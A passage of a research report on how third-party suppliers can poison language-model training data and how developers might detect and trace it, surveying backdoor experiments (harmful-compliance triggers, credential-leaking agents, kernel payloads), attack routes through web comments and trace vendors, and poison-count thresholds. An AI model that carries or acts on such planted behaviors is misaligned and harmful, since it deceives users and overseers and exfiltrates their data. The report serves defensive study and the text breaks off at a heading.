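# Detecting training data poisoning by third-party suppliers and tracing it to its source

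## How outside data enters training, and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately adds or changes examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed to this because their developers train them on far more text than any staff could write or read. Developers scrape web pages, buy datasets, pay contractors for answers and judgments, and reuse the output of other models. In this report, a supplier is any outside source of training data, including websites, vendors, annotators, dataset publishers, and other models. Any supplier can pass on poisoned data, knowingly or not. A developer with a compromised model therefore has to find out what the model does wrong and which supplier's data caused it.

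### The stages of training and who supplies them

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the model into an assistant or into an agent that takes actions such as running commands.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The listed sources include Common Crawl (a non-profit's large snapshot of the web), pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, archives from partners, and private datasets from third parties that OpenAI does not name. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where outsiders publish code and data. According to *Agentic Large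 Language Models* (2026), developers then remove duplicate web addresses and documents, filter for safety, and give more weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books. Some of the text on a website may come from its visitors, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who use features that accept visitor contributions to place text on pages they do not own.

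Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on pairs of an instruction and a good response, which human annotators write, often with help from other models. For every pair, training raises the probability that the model gives that response to that instruction. It treats pairs bought from a third party the same way as pairs the developer wrote, which lets a poisoner influence the model's responses.

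Preference training teaches the model which of two acceptable-looking answers people prefer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. In both methods, each example is just two answers and a label marking the preferred one, so anyone who swaps the label makes that example favor the answer the annotator rejected.

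Reinforcement learning has since spread well beyond human preferences. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, in a simulated workspace, and an automatic checker determines whether the attempt earns a reward. Together, the task, workspace and checker are called an RL environment. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call these environments central to how the leading labs train, and cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. A supplier at this stage delivers more than text, and one that writes the checker decides what the model is rewarded for.

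Firms that supply post-training data have become large. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce and grade material for AI labs, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, according to a Chinese summary of US press reports by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a problem at Mercor could affect several competing labs. Developers also get training data from models. OpenAI made synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with three of its earlier models and also used third-party models. Users supply data too when a developer trains on their conversations, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when users' settings allow it.

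*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) separates the stages of training by who can poison them. Anyone who can put text on the web has some chance of reaching pretraining data, while poisoning a later stage takes access that an ordinary web user lacks. If that holds, far fewer people could have planted a behavior that came from fine-tuning data. The claim about access probably holds for purchased data, but less well for user conversations, since anyone can be a user.

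Nobody outside the developer can fully list the sources of a model's training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the research group AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), reports that no provider named the specific websites it had crawled, and that most of those citing Common Crawl omitted which dated version they had used. The developer knows more, but its vendors can have suppliers of their own. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document, reportedly from the data-labeling firm Surge AI, listing websites for gig workers to use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. Anthropic could record that the resulting text came from Surge and still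 not know which website a given sentence came from.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a whole situation. Three quantities describe an attack:

- The poison count is the number of poisoned examples.
- The poison rate is their share of the training data.
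- The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behavior appears. For a backdoor, the tester puts the trigger into those inputs, and then runs a second test without it.

An experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all of them. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed a refusal of a harmful request. In 90 of the refusal examples (the poison count), they added a fixed, ordinary English phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. The poison rate is 2% of the refusals but only about 0.37% of the whole set, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was above 90% on harmful requests that contained the phrase and near zero on those that did not.

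Poison can also work without a trigger. A supplier might slip in examples that favor one company's product, and the model would then lean toward that product in every conversation. Ordinary questions can reveal this untriggered bias, provided that someone thinks to ask them and has a clean model to compare with. The bias is hard to tell apart from leanings the model picked up from thousands of honest examples.

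Attackers design a backdoor to score near zero on inputs without its trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that backdoors (which they call trojans) stay dormant during normal testing. Passing ordinary tests is therefore very weak evidence against a backdoor, though it is fair evidence against a bias.

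### Bad data without an attacker

Poisoning is deliberate by definition, but plenty of bad training data has no attacker behind it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns that third-party data may be wrong by accident or through malice. It lists duplicates, missing documentation and statistical bias as risks alongside poisoning.

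The same guidance gives a rule of thumb for distinguishing an attack from drift, the slow change in the data that reaches a system in use. A gradual decline in performance suggests drift, while an abrupt change makes an attack more likely. This seems reasonable if someone is monitoring the system's accuracy, but it does not help much with a backdoor, which may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

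Even a behavior with a clear trigger might not have been planted by anyone. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these in the same way as planted ones. They conclude that this makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. An investigator who finds a trigger therefore has reason to look for a culprit, but not yet proof that there is one.

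Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese and American data trade, reports that labs have blacklisted suppliers after discovering that their data was a mess. It also repeats accounts of vendors selling synthetic data with experts' endorsements attached. This is unsurprising given that one record of a user's behavior can fetch 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a work task about 10,000. Such a vendor may be defrauding its customer without poisoning the data, since it isn't trying to cause any particular model behavior. But a false account of who made the data undermines any later attempt to trace it.

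Errors can also be very common in material that people have already checked. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability. Huxiu reports that an inspection of 138 of the test's problems found substantial faults in 59.4%, which it treats as a quality failure rather than sabotage. Flagging every faulty example as a possible attack would leave a reviewer little time for other work.

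### From a bad behavior to a responsible supplier

An invented case makes the work of an investigation concrete. A developer fine-tunes a coding assistant on 100,000 examples, 20,000 from each of five suppliers, A to E. In 250 of supplier D's examples, an ordinary-looking file path is tied to an unsafe command, and the assistant learns to issue the command when it meets the path. The path is the trigger. The poison count is 250, the same number of documents that sufficed to plant a backdoor in a well-known pretraining experiment, and the poison rate is 0.25%. The developer knows none of this and has to work through four steps:

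1. Notice the behavior.
2. Find the examples that caused it.
3. Find who supplied those examples.
4. Judge whether that supplier acted deliberately, was careless, or was itself a victim.

Suppose a customer has that path in a project and reports that the assistant ran something dangerous. The developer now knows what the assistant did, but not necessarily which part of a long input triggered it, and can't search the data for the trigger until it has been identified. Even then, the search will return every example that contains the path, and suppliers A, B, C and E may have used it innocently because it looks ordinary. A text search can't establish that certain examples caused the behavior, because that would mean showing that the assistant would not have learned it without them.

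Sometimes no single set of examples is responsible for a backdoor. When Sanderson and colleagues put the models with the planted phrase through a further stage of clean preference training, the attack success rate fell to near zero. They also poisoned only the preference data, which was used for a reward model and the reinforcement learning that followed. Reversing 5% of the comparisons did not produce a meaningful success rate. When they poisoned both stages with the same trigger, the backdoor returned. If the two batches had come from different suppliers, each supplier could have correctly shown that its own data did no harm in isolation.

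The developer may find the 250 examples and still not know who supplied them. Before training, the developer will have shuffled the five deliveries together, removed duplicates and perhaps rewritten some examples in a common format. If the label "D" was lost along the way, the developer has only the text of the examples to work from. If suppliers B and D both delivered the same example and the developer kept one copy, that copy may be labeled "B". Even a label of "D" shows only who delivered the example, and someone else may have written it.

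Judging intent requires yet another kind of evidence, because the 250 examples could be identical whether Supplier D planted them, bought cheap synthetic data and passed it on unread, or was hacked. Contracts, access logs and payment records might distinguish these cases. The NSA guidance describes one way an outsider can compromise a publisher's dataset. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can buy domains that have expired and replace the content the list points to. Vendors can also be attacked directly. 茄子 reports that Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026 and that Meta suspended its work with the company. Huxiu puts the leak at 4 terabytes. Both accounts concern security and stolen data, and neither mentions altered training examples, but the attack shows that a major supplier can be compromised.

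An investigation can also begin without a complaint. A reviewer might spot D's odd examples before training and have to work out whether they would have caused any unwanted behavior. Or a developer might learn of a break-in at D and have 20,000 suspect examples without knowing whether any are poisoned.

Four defenses address different parts of this problem. Screening looks for poisoned examples in the data and removes or rewrites them before training. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of the trained model. A provenance record logs where each piece of data came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. A model audit searches the trained model for planted behavior, by questioning it or by examining its internals.

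Official guidance already recommends versions of several of these measures. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists filtering data, checking the integrity of downloads and examining a model's internals, but warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult". The NSA guidance asks for a cryptographically signed log of data changes that people can add to but not delete from, partly so that an organization can trace maliciously modified data to its source.

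## Routes from scraped, bought and crowdsourced data into a model

To poison a model, an attacker has to get text past the people and filters that control what reaches training. For web data, these are site owners, crawler operators and the developer's filters. For purchased data, they may be only the vendor's reviewers and whatever checks the customer runs. The route also affects any later investigation, because it determines how many people could have planted the text and whether they left a record.

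### Scraped web pages

Early research on web poisoning focused on particular sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two attacks that need no access to a developer's systems. One is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses, the weakness that the NSA guidance describes. An attacker who buys a domain after the dataset's publisher has listed its pages controls what developers later download from it.

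The other attack targets the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers usually train on. An attacker makes a false edit shortly before a snapshot. Volunteers may revert the edit within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps it. An investigator would at least have some evidence, since Wikipedia saves the history of every page.

Wikipedia, however, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* therefore examines how much text an outsider could get into a corpus through the comment sections of ordinary websites. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts outside text, that the text survives conversion from web page to plain text, and that the page then survives filtering.

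The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They worked on saved copies of the pages and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments in the copies with their own short question-and-answer texts, then ran the copies through the text extractor and filters that produced Dolma 3. The last column of this table applies the rates they measured to a million crawled pages.

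| Stage | Who controls it | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Site owner | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | Crawler operator or data provider | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | Developer | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filters keep the page | Developer | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The quality filter keeps the page | Developer | 47.1% | 1,300 |

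The developer's three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries. To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that planted a backdoor in a well-known pretraining experiment, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most of those pages would have no comments, and the attacker would post on only about 6,500, a small job for existing comment-spam software.

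The figure of 190,000 is probably too low. It assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, but the researchers' own survey of comment platforms found that only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) accepted comments without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search more than 800,000 pages, although the number of comments to post would stay about the same if the filters treat these pages like the others. Some sites also run spam protection that a saved copy of the page does not show.

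Better wording does not seem to help the attacker much. GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. The filters passed 7.2% of genuine comments, only slightly more than the share of planted ones. This makes sense because the filters score whole documents, so a comment's survival depends largely on the quality of the article it appears with.

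The estimate rests on one open set of filters, so other developers' numbers could differ a lot. The large labs run their own crawlers and do not publish their filters. Attackers can test against published filters. Models for languages with little text online may be easier targets, since the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the data.

Poison that reaches the corpus must also survive later training. In the researchers' training runs, later fine-tuning removed most of the bias they had planted in their larger models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a different design, a web-style poison that survived clean post-training and left a working backdoor in an agent.

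Advertisements failed as a route into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites without asking their owners. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before the browser runs the scripts that fetch the ads. Among more than a million ad slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad.

The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser so that the ads would appear. In 75.9% of the ad slots, the ad sat in an iframe, a separate page embedded in the main one, and the browser hides an iframe's content from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, not anything advertisers had written. Ad networks isolate ads for their own reasons, but doing so also helps keep advertisers' text out of training data.

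The comment route would be very hard to investigate. A developer that found all 250 documents and had kept the web address of each would have a list of up to 250 site owners, most or all of them innocent. The person who wrote the comments would not be on it, except perhaps under a made-up username.

### Purchased traces and poisoned workplaces

Developers train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and what it did. They buy traces, download them, or have a stronger "teacher" model produce them. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways into this supply chain:

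- A data provider mixes poisoned traces into the ones it delivers.
- A model publisher releases a base model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it.
- Someone who controls a website or a software tool hides instructions in it, and the developer's teacher model obeys them while it is collecting traces.

The researchers used two standard tests for agents. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer service requests using software tools, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. In both tests, the planted behavior was to send private information to an outside server when the agent saw the trigger.

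The dishonest data provider needed only a small share of poisoned data. For τ-Bench, adding 100 poisoned samples (2.5%) to about 4,000 clean ones from a simulated shop gave an attack success rate of 97%. The rate was only 1% with 80 poisoned samples and zero with 40. For WebArena, poisoning 1% of about 45,000 recorded steps gave a success rate of 99%, and the smallest number of poisoned steps with any effect was 225. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so a customer who judged the data by the finished agent's performance would have found nothing wrong.

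Larger models were no safer. With 5% poison on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The form of the trigger mattered more than model size. On WebArena, a trigger made of ordinary descriptive text worked in 98.2% of cases, while a random-looking string of the same length worked in 8.4%. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose triggers that look normal, so looking for gibberish is not a reliable way for reviewers to find them.

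The backdoor in the base model also survived clean training. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples, the model still leaked data in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and all WebArena tasks. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, found that clean preference training removed a backdoor almost entirely. The two results are compatible because Boisvert and colleagues planted their backdoor with a very high poison rate, 25% or 50%, and their clean training was further fine-tuning rather than preference training. A developer can't assume that training on its own clean data will remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

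An attacker who poisons a website or tool never touches the dataset. On τ-Bench, the researchers added instructions to the output of a tool that looked like a compliance log. The teacher model followed them, and 200 of the 4,000 resulting samples (5%) contained the leak. On WebArena, they hid the instructions in web pages. One model then labeled each trace with a goal and another discarded traces that made no sense, but 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3% of the total) remained.

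Agents trained on these samples obeyed the hidden instructions 100% of the time on τ-Bench and about 92% on WebArena. Training accounts for only part of this, because the trigger was the instruction text itself, and agents often follow such text even without poisoned training (prompt injection). Before fine-tuning, the same text worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The poisoned traces thus made an occasional mistake nearly reliable, which is a somewhat weaker effect than adding a new behavior with an unrelated trigger.

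Boisvert and colleagues also ran the data past four guardrail models, which are built to flag harmful content. On the data provider's traces, no guardrail caught more than 7.8% of the poisoned data. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean data, because it flagged the addresses and card numbers that customer service work naturally contains. One guardrail did much better on the traces from poisoned websites, which contained the hidden instructions as readable text. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms, but it missed more than 370, and 225 had been enough to have some effect.

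GPT-5 mini, reviewing the finished agent's actions as it worked, caught every leak on WebArena and raised no false alarms. On τ-Bench, it caught none and flagged 89% of legitimate actions. Sending customer data to a server is a normal part of many jobs, so identifying a leak requires understanding the job.

The three routes would leave an investigator with different evidence. Poisoned traces from a data provider carry that provider's name if the developer kept the source labels. A backdoored base model leaves no bad examples in the developer's data. Traces from a poisoned website would carry the developer's name, because its teacher model produced them, so the investigator would have to look inside each trace to see which sites and tools the teacher had used.

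### Crowdsourced answers and preferences

Crowdsourced workers differ in how much they control. A worker who writes model answers can do roughly what a dishonest trace vendor can. In a week or two, one person could write the 90 poisoned answers that were enough for Sanderson and colleagues.

A worker who only compares answers contributes much less data, since they just choose between two texts that someone else produced. Those choices may be enough to bias a model. Planting a backdoor is harder because the trigger has to appear in the prompt, so the worker needs to write prompts too.

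In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied a worker who poisons preference data by writing harmful requests, adding a secret word to them and marking the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack succeeds, the model complies with any harmful request that contains the secret word. On models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the preference data for the backdoor to survive the whole training process.

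That poison rate is high compared with the rates that work in fine-tuning because of how the training works. The language model receives only the reward model's scores, so it learns the planted behavior only if it happens to produce that behavior on a prompt with the trigger and gets a high score. This is consistent with the result from Sanderson and colleagues, who could not plant a backdoor with reversed comparisons alone.

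Direct preference optimization trains the model on preference data without a separate reward model as a buffer. Pathmanathan and colleagues, in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), found that poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data could be enough to compromise a model trained this way, compared with at least 4% for methods that use a reward model and reinforcement learning.

If 200 workers share a labeling job equally, each supplies 0.5% of the data. One dishonest worker could be enough to poison a model trained with direct preference optimization, while the attack Rando and Tramèr studied would take about ten working together. A vendor can make this harder by giving each comparison to several workers and keeping the majority's choice. This doesn't help if the vendor itself is dishonest, or if an intruder in its systems changes the labels after the vote.

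These preference experiments all used fairly small open models and public datasets. They show which training methods are more vulnerable to poisoning, but the exact thresholds may not apply to a large lab that mixes several methods and checks its labels.

### Public demonstrations

Several people have gone beyond academic benchmarks and built compromised versions of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The most widely reported case is that of the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear in July 2026. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that she first trained a model to write code in a new style, which it kept using even when told directly to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The flaw kept appearing for new requests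 and in unfamiliar subject areas, and larger models were easier to corrupt than small ones.

The work took about an hour, and *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that it cost less than $100. The low cost is a reason to worry about models downloaded from strangers, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk from data suppliers. Paxton-Fear chose the examples and ran the training herself, so her ten examples were not mixed with thousands of honest ones and did not have to pass anyone's checks. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, and a model that regularly writes flawed code should be easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered.

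Two other demonstrations did use triggers, both of them situations rather than phrases. Antipov describes a model built by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin. The model quietly sent data out through an email tool when it worked on drug development. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. When asked to change the kernel, they inserted a potentially malicious payload every time. Training each model took a single graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours.

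Any request for a kernel change would have set off the behavior in the AISLE models, with no secret phrase needed. A buyer who tested them only on general programming would have found nothing. This kind of trigger is easier to find by accident than a secret phrase, but a tester has to think to test the right kind of task.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November 12 post from Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. The post covers two of the routes in *Malice in Agentland*, a sign that Microsoft now considers them worth warning customers about.

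### Reported incidents

The most serious known breach of a training-data supplier is the one at Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces it to an attack on Trivy, a security scanner, by a group called TeamPCP. Through that attack, the group obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting programs to AI services. On March 27, 2026, it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were online for about 40 minutes and affected thousands of companies, including Mercor.

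According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the stolen material included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* reports at least seven class actions. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

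Neither account mentions altered training data, and nor do the reports by 茄子 and Huxiu. In The Next Web's report, "poisoned" refers to the LiteLLM library, which carried ordinary malware. Altering data may still have been possible, because the malware collected passwords and keys for databases and cloud storage, and such keys often allow changes as well as copying. The labs were reportedly worried about what had been taken from Mercor, and finding alterations would require a separate check. However, the thieves seem to have wanted money, since a group called Lapsus$ put the data up for auction, and altered training examples would have been much harder to sell.

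The breach could still help a future poisoner. The Next Web reports that it may have exposed how Mercor's customers select data and what instructions they give for labeling it. An attacker who knew those rules could write examples that satisfied them.

An earlier case is often cited as real-world poisoning, though the evidence for it is thinner. In February 2025, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) described an attack it called "Basilisk Venom". Pliny, a well-known writer of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules), had published on GitHub a collection covering more than 25 models. When a prompt mentioned Pliny's username and asked the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to "liberate" itself, the model dropped its usual restrictions, even without internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained on the collection.

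They may well be right, since crawlers commonly collect public GitHub pages. But they worked backwards from the model's replies and did not examine any training data. DeepSeek R1 could also have picked up Pliny's reputation from news stories and social media, or simply followed a prompt that spelled out the desired response. Trying the same prompt with an invented username would have helped to separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether the jailbreaks were published to influence future models. The account refers back to a discussion in July 2024 about planting text for such models to learn, but people publish jailbreaks mainly for other people to use.

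Propaganda networks raise a similar difficulty on a much larger scale. The best-known candidate is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that AI models might be the intended audience, since the sites publish a great deal and attract few human readers. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to its test questions. Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year, found a rate of about 5% and concluded that chatbots used these sites mainly on subjects that better sources had not covered.

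Neither number measures poisoning of training data. Many chatbots search the web while answering, and one that cites a Pravda page has probably found it that way. To show that the network had reached the training data, a researcher would need to turn search off and compare the model with one trained without those sites, which outsiders usually can't do. The attempt is still plausible, because HALFLIFE suggests that a determined outsider can get text into a web corpus, and a network that owns its sites can publish text without relying on other sites' comment sections.

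No public case shows a commercial supplier poisoning a deployed model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) likewise found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned widely used open-source models. It also warns that nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, so the lack of known cases is only limited reassurance. A developer that caught a supplier might also prefer to end the contract quietly. Still, a vendor that sells to large labs would risk its whole business by poisoning their data, and the attackers who broke into Mercor apparently found it more profitable to steal the data than to change it.

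## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If attacks do need a fixed share, clean data dilutes the poison, and large models are harder to attack because developers train them on more text. The opposing view is that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data there is.

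The amount of poisoned data an attack needs determines how small a supplier can be and still do harm. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens. If an attack had to poison 0.1% of them, it would need more than 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of the average length in the main experiment on this question. Few suppliers could deliver that much poison unnoticed. Even Wikipedia, with 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, would be too small. If 250 documents are enough, a single contractor could write them, and an investigator can't rule out any supplier for being too small.

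In the invented coding assistant case, supplier D's 250 poisoned examples made up 0.25% of the data. If the developer added 900,000 clean examples from other suppliers, D's poisoned examples would make up only 0.025%. The backdoor should then weaken if its strength depends on the poisoned share of the data, but survive if it depends on the number of poisoned examples.

### The 250-document experiment

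The strongest evidence that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned documents is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They generally used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The 13-billion-parameter models therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest models. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and repeated every setup three times.

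The attack trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers then had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger increased the output's perplexity (how unpredictable the text is). An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at all four model sizes, while the attack failed at every size with 100.

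The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Yet the larger models were no harder to poison. In the charts in Anthropic's account, the smallest models were affected least, with a final increase of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest sizes. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each case.

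One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. Another is probably that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text. Adding clean documents that lack the trigger doesn't train the model to respond to it differently.

The same researchers then planted a different behavior, switching from English to German, in a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. This effect would not weaken an attack by a supplier whose poison is spread thinly through a shuffled dataset.

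Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any post-training. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviors, such as writing vulnerable code. It also argues that the number of documents was never an attacker's main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page entered the training data could make that page longer. This is true of an attacker who owns a site, but someone who posts comments on other people's pages has to get each comment past the filters.

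### The count in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the poison count still mattered far more than the poison rate. They summarized the results with a fitted formula:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the exponent is −1 and the success rate is close to zero. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. The number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

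Training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, they needed 20 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and 90 poisoned examples at the lowest. A supplier normally doesn't know the customer's learning rate, so it can't predict exactly how much poisoned data it needs.

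The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the planted behavior. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor attack whose poisoned examples teach a model only to answer "Sure" when it sees the trigger. About 50 of these examples were enough for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The models often went on to give harmful answers too.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) tested a more complicated backdoor in an agent with 4 billion parameters. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server. Across 161 training runs, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate. Success rates showed no steady trend as the proportion of poisoned data increased. Near the 750-example threshold, the outcome depended on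 the random seed, and four runs on the same mix of data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

| Experiment | Planted behavior | Stage | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Answers "Sure" | Fine-tuning | About 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switches to German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 at a standard setting |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Leaks private data | Fine-tuning | 100 (80 barely worked) |
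| Souly and colleagues, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Produces gibberish | Pretraining | 250 (100 failed) |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploads credentials alongside the real task | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 (none worked below 750) |

More elaborate behaviors seem to need more examples, though the experiments also used different models, settings and definitions of success. Even the largest number in the table is small for a commercial vendor, and would be 5% of supplier D's delivery in the invented case.

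Clean data can also help the attacker by keeping a backdoor hidden, since one that fires on ordinary requests is easy to notice. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the backdoor almost never fired without its trigger in 31 of 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. The same was true of only 7 of 27 models trained on mostly poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also found cases where adding clean examples turned a failed backdoor into a reliable one.

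The number of poisoned examples is only a rough guide to the danger. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and got success rates from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. Most experiments choose poisoned examples at random, so their thresholds may overstate how many a careful attacker needs. However, finding the best examples took a few hundred trial fine-tuning runs, which is a lot of work for a lone annotator. The share of poisoned data can also affect success, as it does for Phantom Transfer, a fine-tuning attack whose examples look harmless.

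### A pretraining backdoor that runs commands

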